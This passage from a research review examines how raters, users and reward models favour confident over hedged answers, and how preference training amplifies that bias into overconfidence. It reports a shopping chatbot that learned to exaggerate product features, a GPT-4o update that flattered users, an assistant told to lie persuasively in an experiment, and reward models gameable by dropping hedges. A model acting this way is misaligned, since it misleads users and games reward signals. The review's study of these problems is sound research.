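A difference that large could make even an unbiased rater appear to dislike hedges. Such a rater might, for example, always know which answers are right and flip a coin when both are right or both are wrong. If the two answers' accuracy is independent, only the answer with the strengthener will be right in 36% of pairs (0.53 × 0.68), and only the hedged one in 15% (0.32 × 0.47). The rater will choose the answer with the strengthener in that 36% of pairs and in half of the remaining 49%, or about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found a weaker preference in the datasets,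 but the accuracy figures come from different questions and can't be applied to the datasets directly.

Length could distort the comparison in either direction. Raters tend to like longer answers, and longer answers have more room for a hedge, which could hide some of the raters' dislike of hedging. But if cautious answers are short, as Hosking and colleagues found, raters may be rejecting them because they are short.

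Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
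| Reddit comments | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM, on values and controversial topics | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 points |
| Community Alignment, also on values | Says it depends on the person | +1 point |

Raters therefore don't dislike every kind of uncertainty. They seem to want a definite answer when they ask for help, but to be wary of a model that takes sides on a controversial issue. The large penalty in Anthropic's dataset, which Zhou and colleagues also used, persists after accounting for length, but it covers both honest hedging and evasion. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might otherwise dominate raters' choices, so their results can't show how raters treat a hedge on a factual claim.

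Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured correctness in *Feedback Forensics* but didn't control for it. They took 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, and had a language model judge which answer showed more of each trait. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning the trait is unrelated to the votes. Confident statements scored 0.10 and factual correctness 0.11, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

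These preferences are weak. If one answer was more confident than the other in every pair, a score of 0.10 would mean that voters chose the more confident answer 55% of the time. If confidence differed in only half of the pairs, they would have chosen the more confident answer in 60% of those. Findeis and colleagues looked at each trait separately, so voters might have favored confident answers because those answers were more often correct. The language model that labelled the traits could also have mistaken confidence for correctness, as people do.

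Findeis and colleagues' result appears to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found no preference for strengtheners. However, an answer can count as more confident just because it contains fewer hedges, so the result may reflect the same liking for plain statements.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of confidence from that of correctness. Participants saw right and wrong chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with confidence indicators that varied independently of whether the answer was right. They gave answers marked as high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low-confidence. Confidence therefore had a small independent effect, about a sixth of the typical spread in ratings. Most of the indicators were labels, percentages or symbols attached to the answer, which readers may treat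 differently from a hedge within a sentence. Participants also rated answers one at a time instead of choosing between two.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides the best model for a cleaner test. In the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges from a puzzle game in which a human told an AI which pieces to place. The researchers changed the AI's message but kept its move the same. With the original message, people accepted 78% of wrong moves. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and hedged on wrong moves, they accepted only 36% of those moves and still accepted 74% of correct ones. The precise description accounts for part of this improvement. To isolate the effect of the hedge, the researchers showed another group the same description without it, which made the message only about one word shorter on average.

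Poelitz and colleagues knew which moves were wrong and placed the hedges accordingly. When they instead used the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, the hedges could do more harm than good. A rater who has seen many badly placed hedges could reasonably learn to ignore them. But the study measured whether people would accept a move, and people can find a warning useful without preferring the message that contains it.

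A clean test of raters would apply the same controls to a choice between two answers, one plain and one hedged. Both would answer the question with the same opening date for the museum, in about the same number of words. The date would be right in half of the pairs. A rater who knew the date should choose the plain answer when it is right and the hedged one when it is wrong. A rater who chose the plain answer equally often whether the date was right or wrong would be responding to the wording. Some pairs should include "I'm certain it opened in 1911", to show whether raters want certainty or only dislike doubt.

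Why raters reject hedged answers matters less for training than for psychology. Even if they do so only because those answers tend to be wrong, a reward model may still learn to penalise the hedge, since "I'm not sure" is easier to detect than a wrong date. The language model can then score higher by dropping those words, which is much easier than getting the date right.

### What one-shot rating leaves for memory

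Selective memory isn't needed to explain any of these results. A typical rater compares two answers to one question, picks one and moves on to a different question. If nobody tells raters which answer was right, they have no confirmed hits or misses to remember. Apparently nobody has measured how well raters of model answers recall past hits and misses, so there is no direct evidence that selective memory affects their choices. It could still affect them in three ways.

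Hosking and colleagues let each participant complete up to 200 tasks, enough to form an opinion about cautious and assertive answers. At the rates they measured, a crowdworker who read 100 of each would notice errors in about seven cautious answers and two assertive ones, although about 13 cautious and 25 assertive answers would contain errors. On that evidence, the crowdworker would reasonably trust the assertive answers more. Selective memory could widen the gap, but the impression would be badly wrong even with perfect recall.

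In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions while extracting emissions figures from company reports. To vary early impressions, they made the first three of ten suggestions all right for some participants and all wrong for others. This design can test whether early hits make people less alert to later misses, but it can't by itself show that they forgot anything, because an early impression can persist even when someone remembers every suggestion. Beck and colleagues instead emphasise that people accepted more wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, and that their general attitude to AI best predicted how well they did.

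Raters would have a fuller record of a model's right and wrong answers to remember if they learned the correct answer after each choice, as players did in a repeated game that Zhou and colleagues ran with Marvin. Getting such feedback is closer to a regular user's experience than to ordinary rating work.

**Recognition of a model's style.** A rater who uses chatbots at home may recognise one by its formatting, emojis or way of opening a reply, and judge the answer by their opinion of that model. If the rater has forgotten the model's confident errors, that opinion will be too high. This could happen in Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models, but it is much less likely to matter when both come from the same model. Even between different models, this bias would reward overclaiming only if the overrated model also sounded more confident.

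**General beliefs about confident speakers.** This is the most plausible of the three because it doesn't require raters to know anything about the models' records. Raters may already believe that people who sound sure are usually right, partly because they remember the pundits, doctors and colleagues whose bold claims came true. Beck and colleagues' results show that prior beliefs can matter. Participants who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week before the task caught more of its errors, while those who favored automation relied on the AI too much. However, the survey measured attitudes to AI and automation, not to confident speakers.

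It would be difficult to trace a rater's trust in confident people back to selective memory. Pulford and colleagues' participants expressed more confidence when they had better evidence, so someone who remembered every hit and miss in a group like that would also learn to trust confident people. Raters with selective memory and raters with accurate memory would then both choose the plain statement over the hedged one, and a preference dataset records only the choice.

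## People who use a model repeatedly: does a confident error stick?

Someone who uses the same assistant every day has seen many of its past answers, which a typical rater has not, and their memory of those answers can affect the feedback they give. A thumbs up for an answer the user can't check may partly reflect how well the assistant has done before. Whether the user keeps using it, or recommends it to a colleague, depends even more on an impression built up over weeks. All of this feedback will be too favorable to a model that overclaims if users remember its confident hits and forget its confident misses, but it should discourage overclaiming if they remember the misses better.

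### Five confident errors in a trivia game

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a longer version of their experiment with Marvin, the AI agent that answered questions about national capitals. This time participants saw Marvin's full answers and played 50 rounds, with feedback after each decision. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so participants who always or never relied on Marvin would finish with zero points. To do better, they had to use Marvin's wording to decide when to rely on it.

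The researchers recruited 25 people for each of three versions. In the calibrated version, Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. In the overconfident version, Marvin used strengtheners for five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" (it is Port Vila). In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds. The last 30 rounds were calibrated in every version.

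| Marvin's miscalibrated answers | Right decisions in the early rounds | Right decisions in the later, calibrated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five confident errors | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

Participants with the calibrated Marvin made the right decision 97% of the time. Those who had seen misplaced hedges caught up completely, but those who had seen confident errors did not, even after 30 rounds in which Marvin's wording was a perfect guide.

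The confident errors also changed how participants read hedges. They relied on 9% of the hedged answers, against 3% in the comparison group, although every hedged answer in their version was wrong. If that rate held in the later rounds and half of those answers were hedged, relying on hedged answers would explain only about a third of their mistakes. The rest would come from rejecting roughly one in five confident answers that were right. These participants seem to have stopped treating Marvin's tone as reliable, whether it was confident or hedged, much as the calibration hypothesis predicts.

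The scoring may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of error. A participant who trusted a confident error lost a point, while one who looked up a hedged right answer only missed the chance to gain one. The groups were also small. To screen out people who weren't trying, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which could have removed some of the people the errors affected most.

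### Betting on the machine

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect when the confidence was a percentage. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, a simulated AI system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the truth. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

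Normally the system was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. After the tenth round, it gave one group five wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal for the remaining 45 rounds. That group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw no such errors. They also judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% in the control group. Five right answers given with very low confidence did less harm.

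At a 30% error rate, the control group would have seen about 18 wrong answers in 60 rounds, and the other group about 21 or 22. Three or four extra errors can hardly explain such a drop in the bets. The other difference between the groups was the confidence attached to five of the errors.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Right judgments after round 40 |
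|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error made no statistically significant difference to people's bets. After five confident errors, their bets stayed low until the end of the game, even though by then they could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, participants lowered their bets most on that subject, but also lowered them on the other.

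A bet in this game measures trust only indirectly. Participants could bet that the system was wrong, so a low bet shows that they were unsure how to read its confidence, which is slightly different from thinking it inaccurate. The game also took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use real systems in bursts, and that longer gaps between uses might weaken trust or mistrust.

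### Leaving the better forecaster

Older research on statistical formulas suggests that people may judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants used application data to predict how well business school students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which were usually their own but in one study were someone else's.

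Before choosing, some participants saw the model's forecasts with the true results, some saw the person's, some saw both and some saw neither. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though most of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen it do better. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 2.6 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen it perform, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't. Seeing the person's larger errors had little effect on confidence in the person.

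Participants mostly saw misses, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that misses weigh more than hits. In the first study, a forecast earned a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the student's true position. The model would have earned $1.78 from ten forecasts, which means it hit the target about 18% of the time. Participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that it would do so 47% of the time. Those who had watched the model make 15 forecasts were closer but still too high, guessing 28%, or 37% if they had watched the person as well.

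So people can stop using a forecaster and still overestimate how often it was right. The participants may have guessed too high because they forgot misses, or because they started with high expectations that 15 forecasts were too few to correct. The mistake that hurt them was preferring a person who was even less accurate.

The model in these studies produced numbers rather than prose and stated no confidence, so it is less clear whether people are as hard on a chatbot. One of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisers with human ones and gave participants feedback. Participants trusted the AI advisers more (83% against 65%), and a record of good advice helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

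### When nobody marks the answers

In the trivia game, the betting game, the forecasting studies and the adviser experiments with free feedback, participants learned the right answer within moments and could not mistake a miss for a hit. Jones and colleagues show how much such quick, clear feedback matters.

In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. About half of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. For each student, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. The last conversation was about the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, on average 95%. In that conversation, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation and others did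 not. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer in the last conversation.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, four errors were enough to make most students resist the assistant. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time (the ten-point difference was not statistically significant). An earlier pair of experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the assistant showed the same pattern. When asked how often the assistant had been wrong, students without feedback gave the same average rating to one that was always wrong as to one that was wrong half the time.

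Students' trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. If the same is true outside the laboratory, users will from the start trust a model that overclaims, even without memorable hits, and will keep trusting it as long as they don't notice its misses.

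The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary use because the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. They also didn't vary how confident it sounded, so the results show when errors count against an assistant, but not whether confident errors count more.

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why everyday users seldom get such clear feedback. People mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to spot. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months to appear, and a failed job application has many possible causes besides a chatbot's advice. Some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer. Madey and Gilovich would call such answers one-sided.

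When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence, about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. A regular user of such a model would often receive confident errors but recognise only some of them.

Users probably recognise an unusual sample of a model's errors, because they can most easily catch mistakes on questions they find easy. Those mistakes may also be especially damaging to their trust in the model. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system to be less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. A user who sees a model miscount the letters in a word might therefore judge it too harshly, while still trusting its account of a tax rule too much.

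Users do not always trust a model less when they know about its errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users about their experiences with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Trust had not changed for 49% of them, but had fallen slightly for 20% and significantly for 31%. Some in the last group had never heard of hallucinations, and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. Others described a gradual decline. One participant trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when it had to be correct.

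The half whose trust didn't change may have already expected errors or thought them unimportant. A survey like this can't measure how many errors people had forgotten, because they could only describe the ones they remembered.

### Rating the advice before and after the purchase

People can also give feedback before anyone can know whether the answer was right. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training a model on such early ratings, using a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. For example, a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution had to ask the chatbot which ones had it. Sometimes the chatbot had no information about a feature, so the honest answer was that it didn't know.

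Another language model played the customer and compared two versions of the chatbot's service. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons for training. In the standard method, the simulated customer chose between the two versions right after the conversation and the decision to buy. In the alternative, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, it saw how the purchase turned out before choosing.

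The researchers scored the real value of each purchase separately. A product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored 1 if it was the cheapest such option, and less if the customer had overpaid. As training on immediate feedback continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate, and in one example it said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them qualified.

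Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

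The regret rate reflects how often buyers chose to return the product. Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. A minute or two later, after people had seen the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a full point.

This is direct evidence for part of the fourth link in the chain, since training on a flawed judgment produced a model that stated falsehoods and guesses as facts. The effect seems to reach beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the version trained with hindsight 0.50. But the models were small by current standards and the evaluator in training was a language model, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be with real customers'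 clicks.

Forgetting did not affect these ratings. The customers who rated immediately had no outcome to forget, and those who rated with hindsight had it in front of them. In real use, a buyer who discovers the television's true resolution three weeks later has to remember what the chatbot said and go back to complain. Buyers who are pleased, or who never check, do neither. Simulated outcomes avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

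### How clicks reached GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how users' ratings enter the training of a real product. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

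Users' opinions also helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their clicks, choices between paired answers and patterns of use with those for the old version. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were good. Two days after the release was complete, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and then withdrew the update.

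The episode is evidence of flattery, not selective memory. OpenAI published no evidence about what users remembered, and people can enjoy agreement when they click without forgetting anything. OpenAI does say that "user memory" sometimes made the flattery worse, but it means the ChatGPT feature that stores information about the user.

OpenAI's remedy could make human memory more important. The company said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery, which may please users at first and annoy them later, and it gives slow consequences time to appear. But a user who judges an assistant after three months has to rely on what they remember of hundreds of answers, many of which they never checked. If users remember confident hits more easily than confident misses, a long-term rating will carry that bias into training more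 strongly than a click made seconds after the answer.

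## From rater to model: reward models that favour confident answers

Raters' choices affect a model only through the scores that training derives from them. Under common training methods, even a slight preference for confident wording can greatly change how a model writes.

### Turning choices into scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry equation, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a single score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

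P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95% of the time. Rearranging the equation gives the difference in scores that corresponds to any set of choices:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters compare two equally good answers and pick the more confident one 55% of the time, the difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

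A reward model learns these scores from examples. In the usual method, which Leng and colleagues describe, the penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.69 if P is 50% and 0.11 if P is 90%. Over many pairs that differ only in wording, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability that raters choose the confident answer matches how often they choose it. A reward model that learns perfectly from these raters will therefore score confident wording 0.20 points higher.

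### How training magnifies a small difference

The language model then learns to write answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, to limit how much the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

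This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The solution is easy to check when there are only two wordings. Suppose the starting model uses the confident wording 30% of the time, and the trained model uses it with probability p. If the difference in reward is d, training maximises

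p × d − β × [p ln(p / 0.3) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.7)].

A small increase in p earns extra reward at the rate d, and adds to the penalty at the rate β × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(0.3 / 0.7)]. The two rates are equal when

p / (1 − p) = (0.3 / 0.7) × exp(d / β).

With d = 0.20 and β = 0.05, exp(d/β) is about 55. The odds of confident wording rise from 0.43 to about 24, so the model now uses it about 96% of the time.

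The raters' odds were only 55 to 45, or 1.22. Training raises that number to the power of 1/β, which is 20 in this case. The weaker the penalty, the more training amplifies the raters' preference. The table shows how often the trained model would use confident wording for other values, again starting from 30%.

| Raters who pick the confident wording | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
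| 51% | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 60% | 49% | 96% | 99.9% |

Selective memory could therefore change a model's wording substantially even if it influenced raters only slightly. If it led otherwise indifferent raters to prefer confident wording 51% of the time, a model trained with β = 0.05 would go from using such wording 30% of the time to about half the time. Such a small change in raters' preferences would be hard to detect in a preference dataset.

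The effect on wrong answers matters most. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and training changes only how it words its answers. Before training, it uses confident wording for 35 of the right answers and three of the wrong ones, so 8% of its confident answers are wrong. If training multiplies the odds of confident wording by 55 for right and wrong answers alike, the model will use it for about 69 right answers and 26 wrong ones. Then 27% of its confident answers are wrong, although it still gets 70 questions right, and it hedges only four of its 30 wrong answers, down from 27.

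These calculations assume that the reward model learned the raters' preference exactly and that training reached the best possible result, though real training may stop well short of it. They also assume that nothing else in the reward depends on confidence. If raters catch many firmly worded errors, the reward for confident wording should be smaller for wrong answers, or even negative. A separate reward for honesty or correctness could also offset the bias. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

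The Bradley–Terry equation also treats disagreement between people as random variation. A 55% preference could mean that every rater is nearly indifferent, or that 55% of them always want confident wording and 45% always want a hedge. Either case produces the same scores, so the trained model would give confident wording 96% of the time even to people who never want it.

### How reward models score a hedge

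At least one real reward model penalises hedges. Zhou and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant reward model, which was trained on the four preference datasets they also analysed. They gave it questions about national capitals, each followed by one of 30 common opening phrases, such as "I think it's", without the rest of the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

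If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry equation, the difference of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, raters preferred plain statements only slightly. The reward model may have exaggerated this preference, or it may have given the unfinished answers unusual scores because they look unlike the complete answers in the training data.

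A later test suggests that the unfinished answers were at least partly responsible. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones on complete answers to questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They wrote two otherwise identical versions of each answer, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In their view, a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

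All five reward models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The one exception was a single benchmark on which a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. Fein and colleagues also measured accuracy, meaning how often a reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one. When they hedged only the right answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The OpenAssistant model lost 9.4 points, while the four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6, so the bias against hedges is not just a flaw of an outdated model.

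Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, led a public ranking of reward models at the time. The table shows its results on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

| How often the reward model scored... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge | 2.4% | 47.1% |
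| a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| a plain right answer above the same answer with a hedge, on questions where it could identify the right answer | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| a plain right answer above the same answer with a hedge, on questions where it could not | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Before the correction, adding a hedge to a right answer made it score below an unhedged wrong answer more than half the time. A language model trained on rewards like these would learn to drop the hedge before it learned to answer correctly.

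The near-100% figures are weak evidence that the penalty for hedging is large. A rater who slightly prefers plain wording will still pick the hedged answer fairly often, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. If it had learned a difference of just 0.20, it would rank the plain version higher in every pair. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a large penalty, because it shows that the penalty for a hedge often outweighed the reward for being correct.

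The correction works on the reward model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from an answer before producing a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for a set of hedged answers and for the plain versions, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that roughly represents hedging. They then removed the part of each new answer's activations that lay along this direction and had the reward model compute its score from what was left.

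This almost eliminated the average loss of accuracy from hedging in the four newer models, and slightly reversed it in the OpenAssistant one. Accuracy on a broader test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also penalised hedges less when they could not identify the right answer (last two rows of the table). A fixed bonus for hedging would have been less useful, since a good reward model should treat hedges on right and wrong answers differently.

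Too strong a correction can remove useful information. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest matched that model's accuracy. For one Skywork model, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength version left it unchanged. Developers would have to tune the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models trained with the corrected rewards overclaim less.

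### Wording before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3 models at three stages of training. When asked to express their certainty, the original model and the version trained on example answers used more hedges than strengtheners. Only the version also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback used more strengtheners. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but that comparison did not separate training on example answers from reinforcement learning.

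The instructions may explain why strengtheners increased even though the raters and the OpenAssistant reward model both favored plain statements over them. A model that has to mention its certainty can't give a plain statement, and strengtheners scored well above hedges. But OpenAI and Meta used their own reward models, so the OpenAssistant scores can only suggest what happened in their training.

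### The same answer with a different confidence score

Leng and colleagues tested the connection between rewards and overconfidence more directly by asking for confidence as a number from 0 to 10. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. They attached to each answer an instruction explaining the scale and a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

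They then gave reward models two copies of the same answer that differed only in the confidence score. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the better or worse of its original pair. When they attached a low score to the better answer and a high score to the worse one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than without scores.

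One of the tested models was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO applies the solution from the worked example in reverse, treating β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability as the reward. This model also favored high confidence scores, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent the bias.

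Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, both for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Neither needs an answer key.

PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The model is trained to give a higher reward to the high-confidence copy if raters had chosen the answer, and to the low-confidence copy if they had rejected it.

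**PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. The final reward is

bare score + 2 × (bare score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average and states a confidence of 9 out of 10 earns a bonus of 0.8. If it scores one point below average, the same confidence costs 0.8.

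The table gives results for Meta's Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without showing its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, within groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.50 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

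| Training | Calibration error | Discrimination | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.208 | 0.59 | 72% |
| Ordinary PPO, never asked for confidence in training | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76% |
| Ordinary PPO, sometimes asked for confidence in training | 0.222 | 0.51 | 77% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77% |

The cleanest comparison is between PPO-M and ordinary PPO with questions about confidence, because the two used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. Ordinary PPO, which used the original reward model, produced nearly twice the calibration error, and the resulting model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for the fourth link in the chain, that training can turn a bias in the reward into an overconfident model.

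Ordinary PPO without those questions lowered calibration error on this test and on three of the other five. Leng and colleagues conclude that preference training generally harms calibration, but these Llama results fit the narrower claim that it does the most harm when the biased reward model scores statements of confidence. Part of the improvement probably comes from the larger share of right answers, since a model whose stated confidence is 90% becomes better calibrated just by being right more often.

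Both corrections also reduced calibration error for another model, Mistral 7B, and scores on general conversation tests stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But some overconfidence remained. On grade-school mathematics problems, again without written reasoning, the starting Llama model got only 12% right with a calibration error of 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. PPO-C reduced the error to 0.80, but the model's stated confidence still averaged about 91%, and it got 10% right. The starting model was already very overconfident, so preference training can't have been the original cause.

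The corrections also have weaknesses. PPO-M treats the rater's choice as a sign that an answer is good. If raters choose firmly worded errors, it will teach the reward model to favor high confidence on those errors. PPO-C encourages extreme confidence because its bonus grows linearly with stated confidence. Suppose a model expects its answer to beat the average by one point with 70% probability and to fall one point short otherwise. Its expected bonus is 0.8 × (confidence − 0.5), which is highest when it claims complete certainty. The plain-gap penalty for forecasters has the same flaw. PPO-C still helped here, perhaps because the original bias was worse.

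### A reward model that penalises lucky answers

Some developers penalise uncertainty on purpose. He, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a reward model for science, mathematics and logic problems that marks down right answers if the answering model was not confident in them. They judged confidence by consistency rather than wording, asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting an answer as confident if it appeared in at least half of the attempts. Only answers that were both right and confident served as good examples for the reward model.

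One argument for penalising low confidence is that a small model sometimes reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and rewarding a lucky guess reinforces that reasoning. Another is that reinforcement learning works better when rewards vary more between answers, and the penalty adds variation that correctness alone doesn't provide.

A language model trained with this reward model averaged 53.1% accuracy on four benchmarks, up from 46.8% before training. Training with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right gave 49.9%, and training with a version of the reward model that had learned from correctness alone gave 48.6%.

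However, the reward model scores an answer from its text alone, without data on how often the answer appeared in repeated attempts, so it has to infer confidence from the wording. He and colleagues suspect that a version trained only on confidence had learned to recognise wording associated with uncertainty. If so, a language model could get a higher reward by reasoning better or just by sounding less tentative. Their results cover accuracy and answer length, which can't show how much of each happened. When a model produces the right answer in only one attempt out of five, hedging that answer is honest, but this reward could discourage it.

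### Unfinished work in current models

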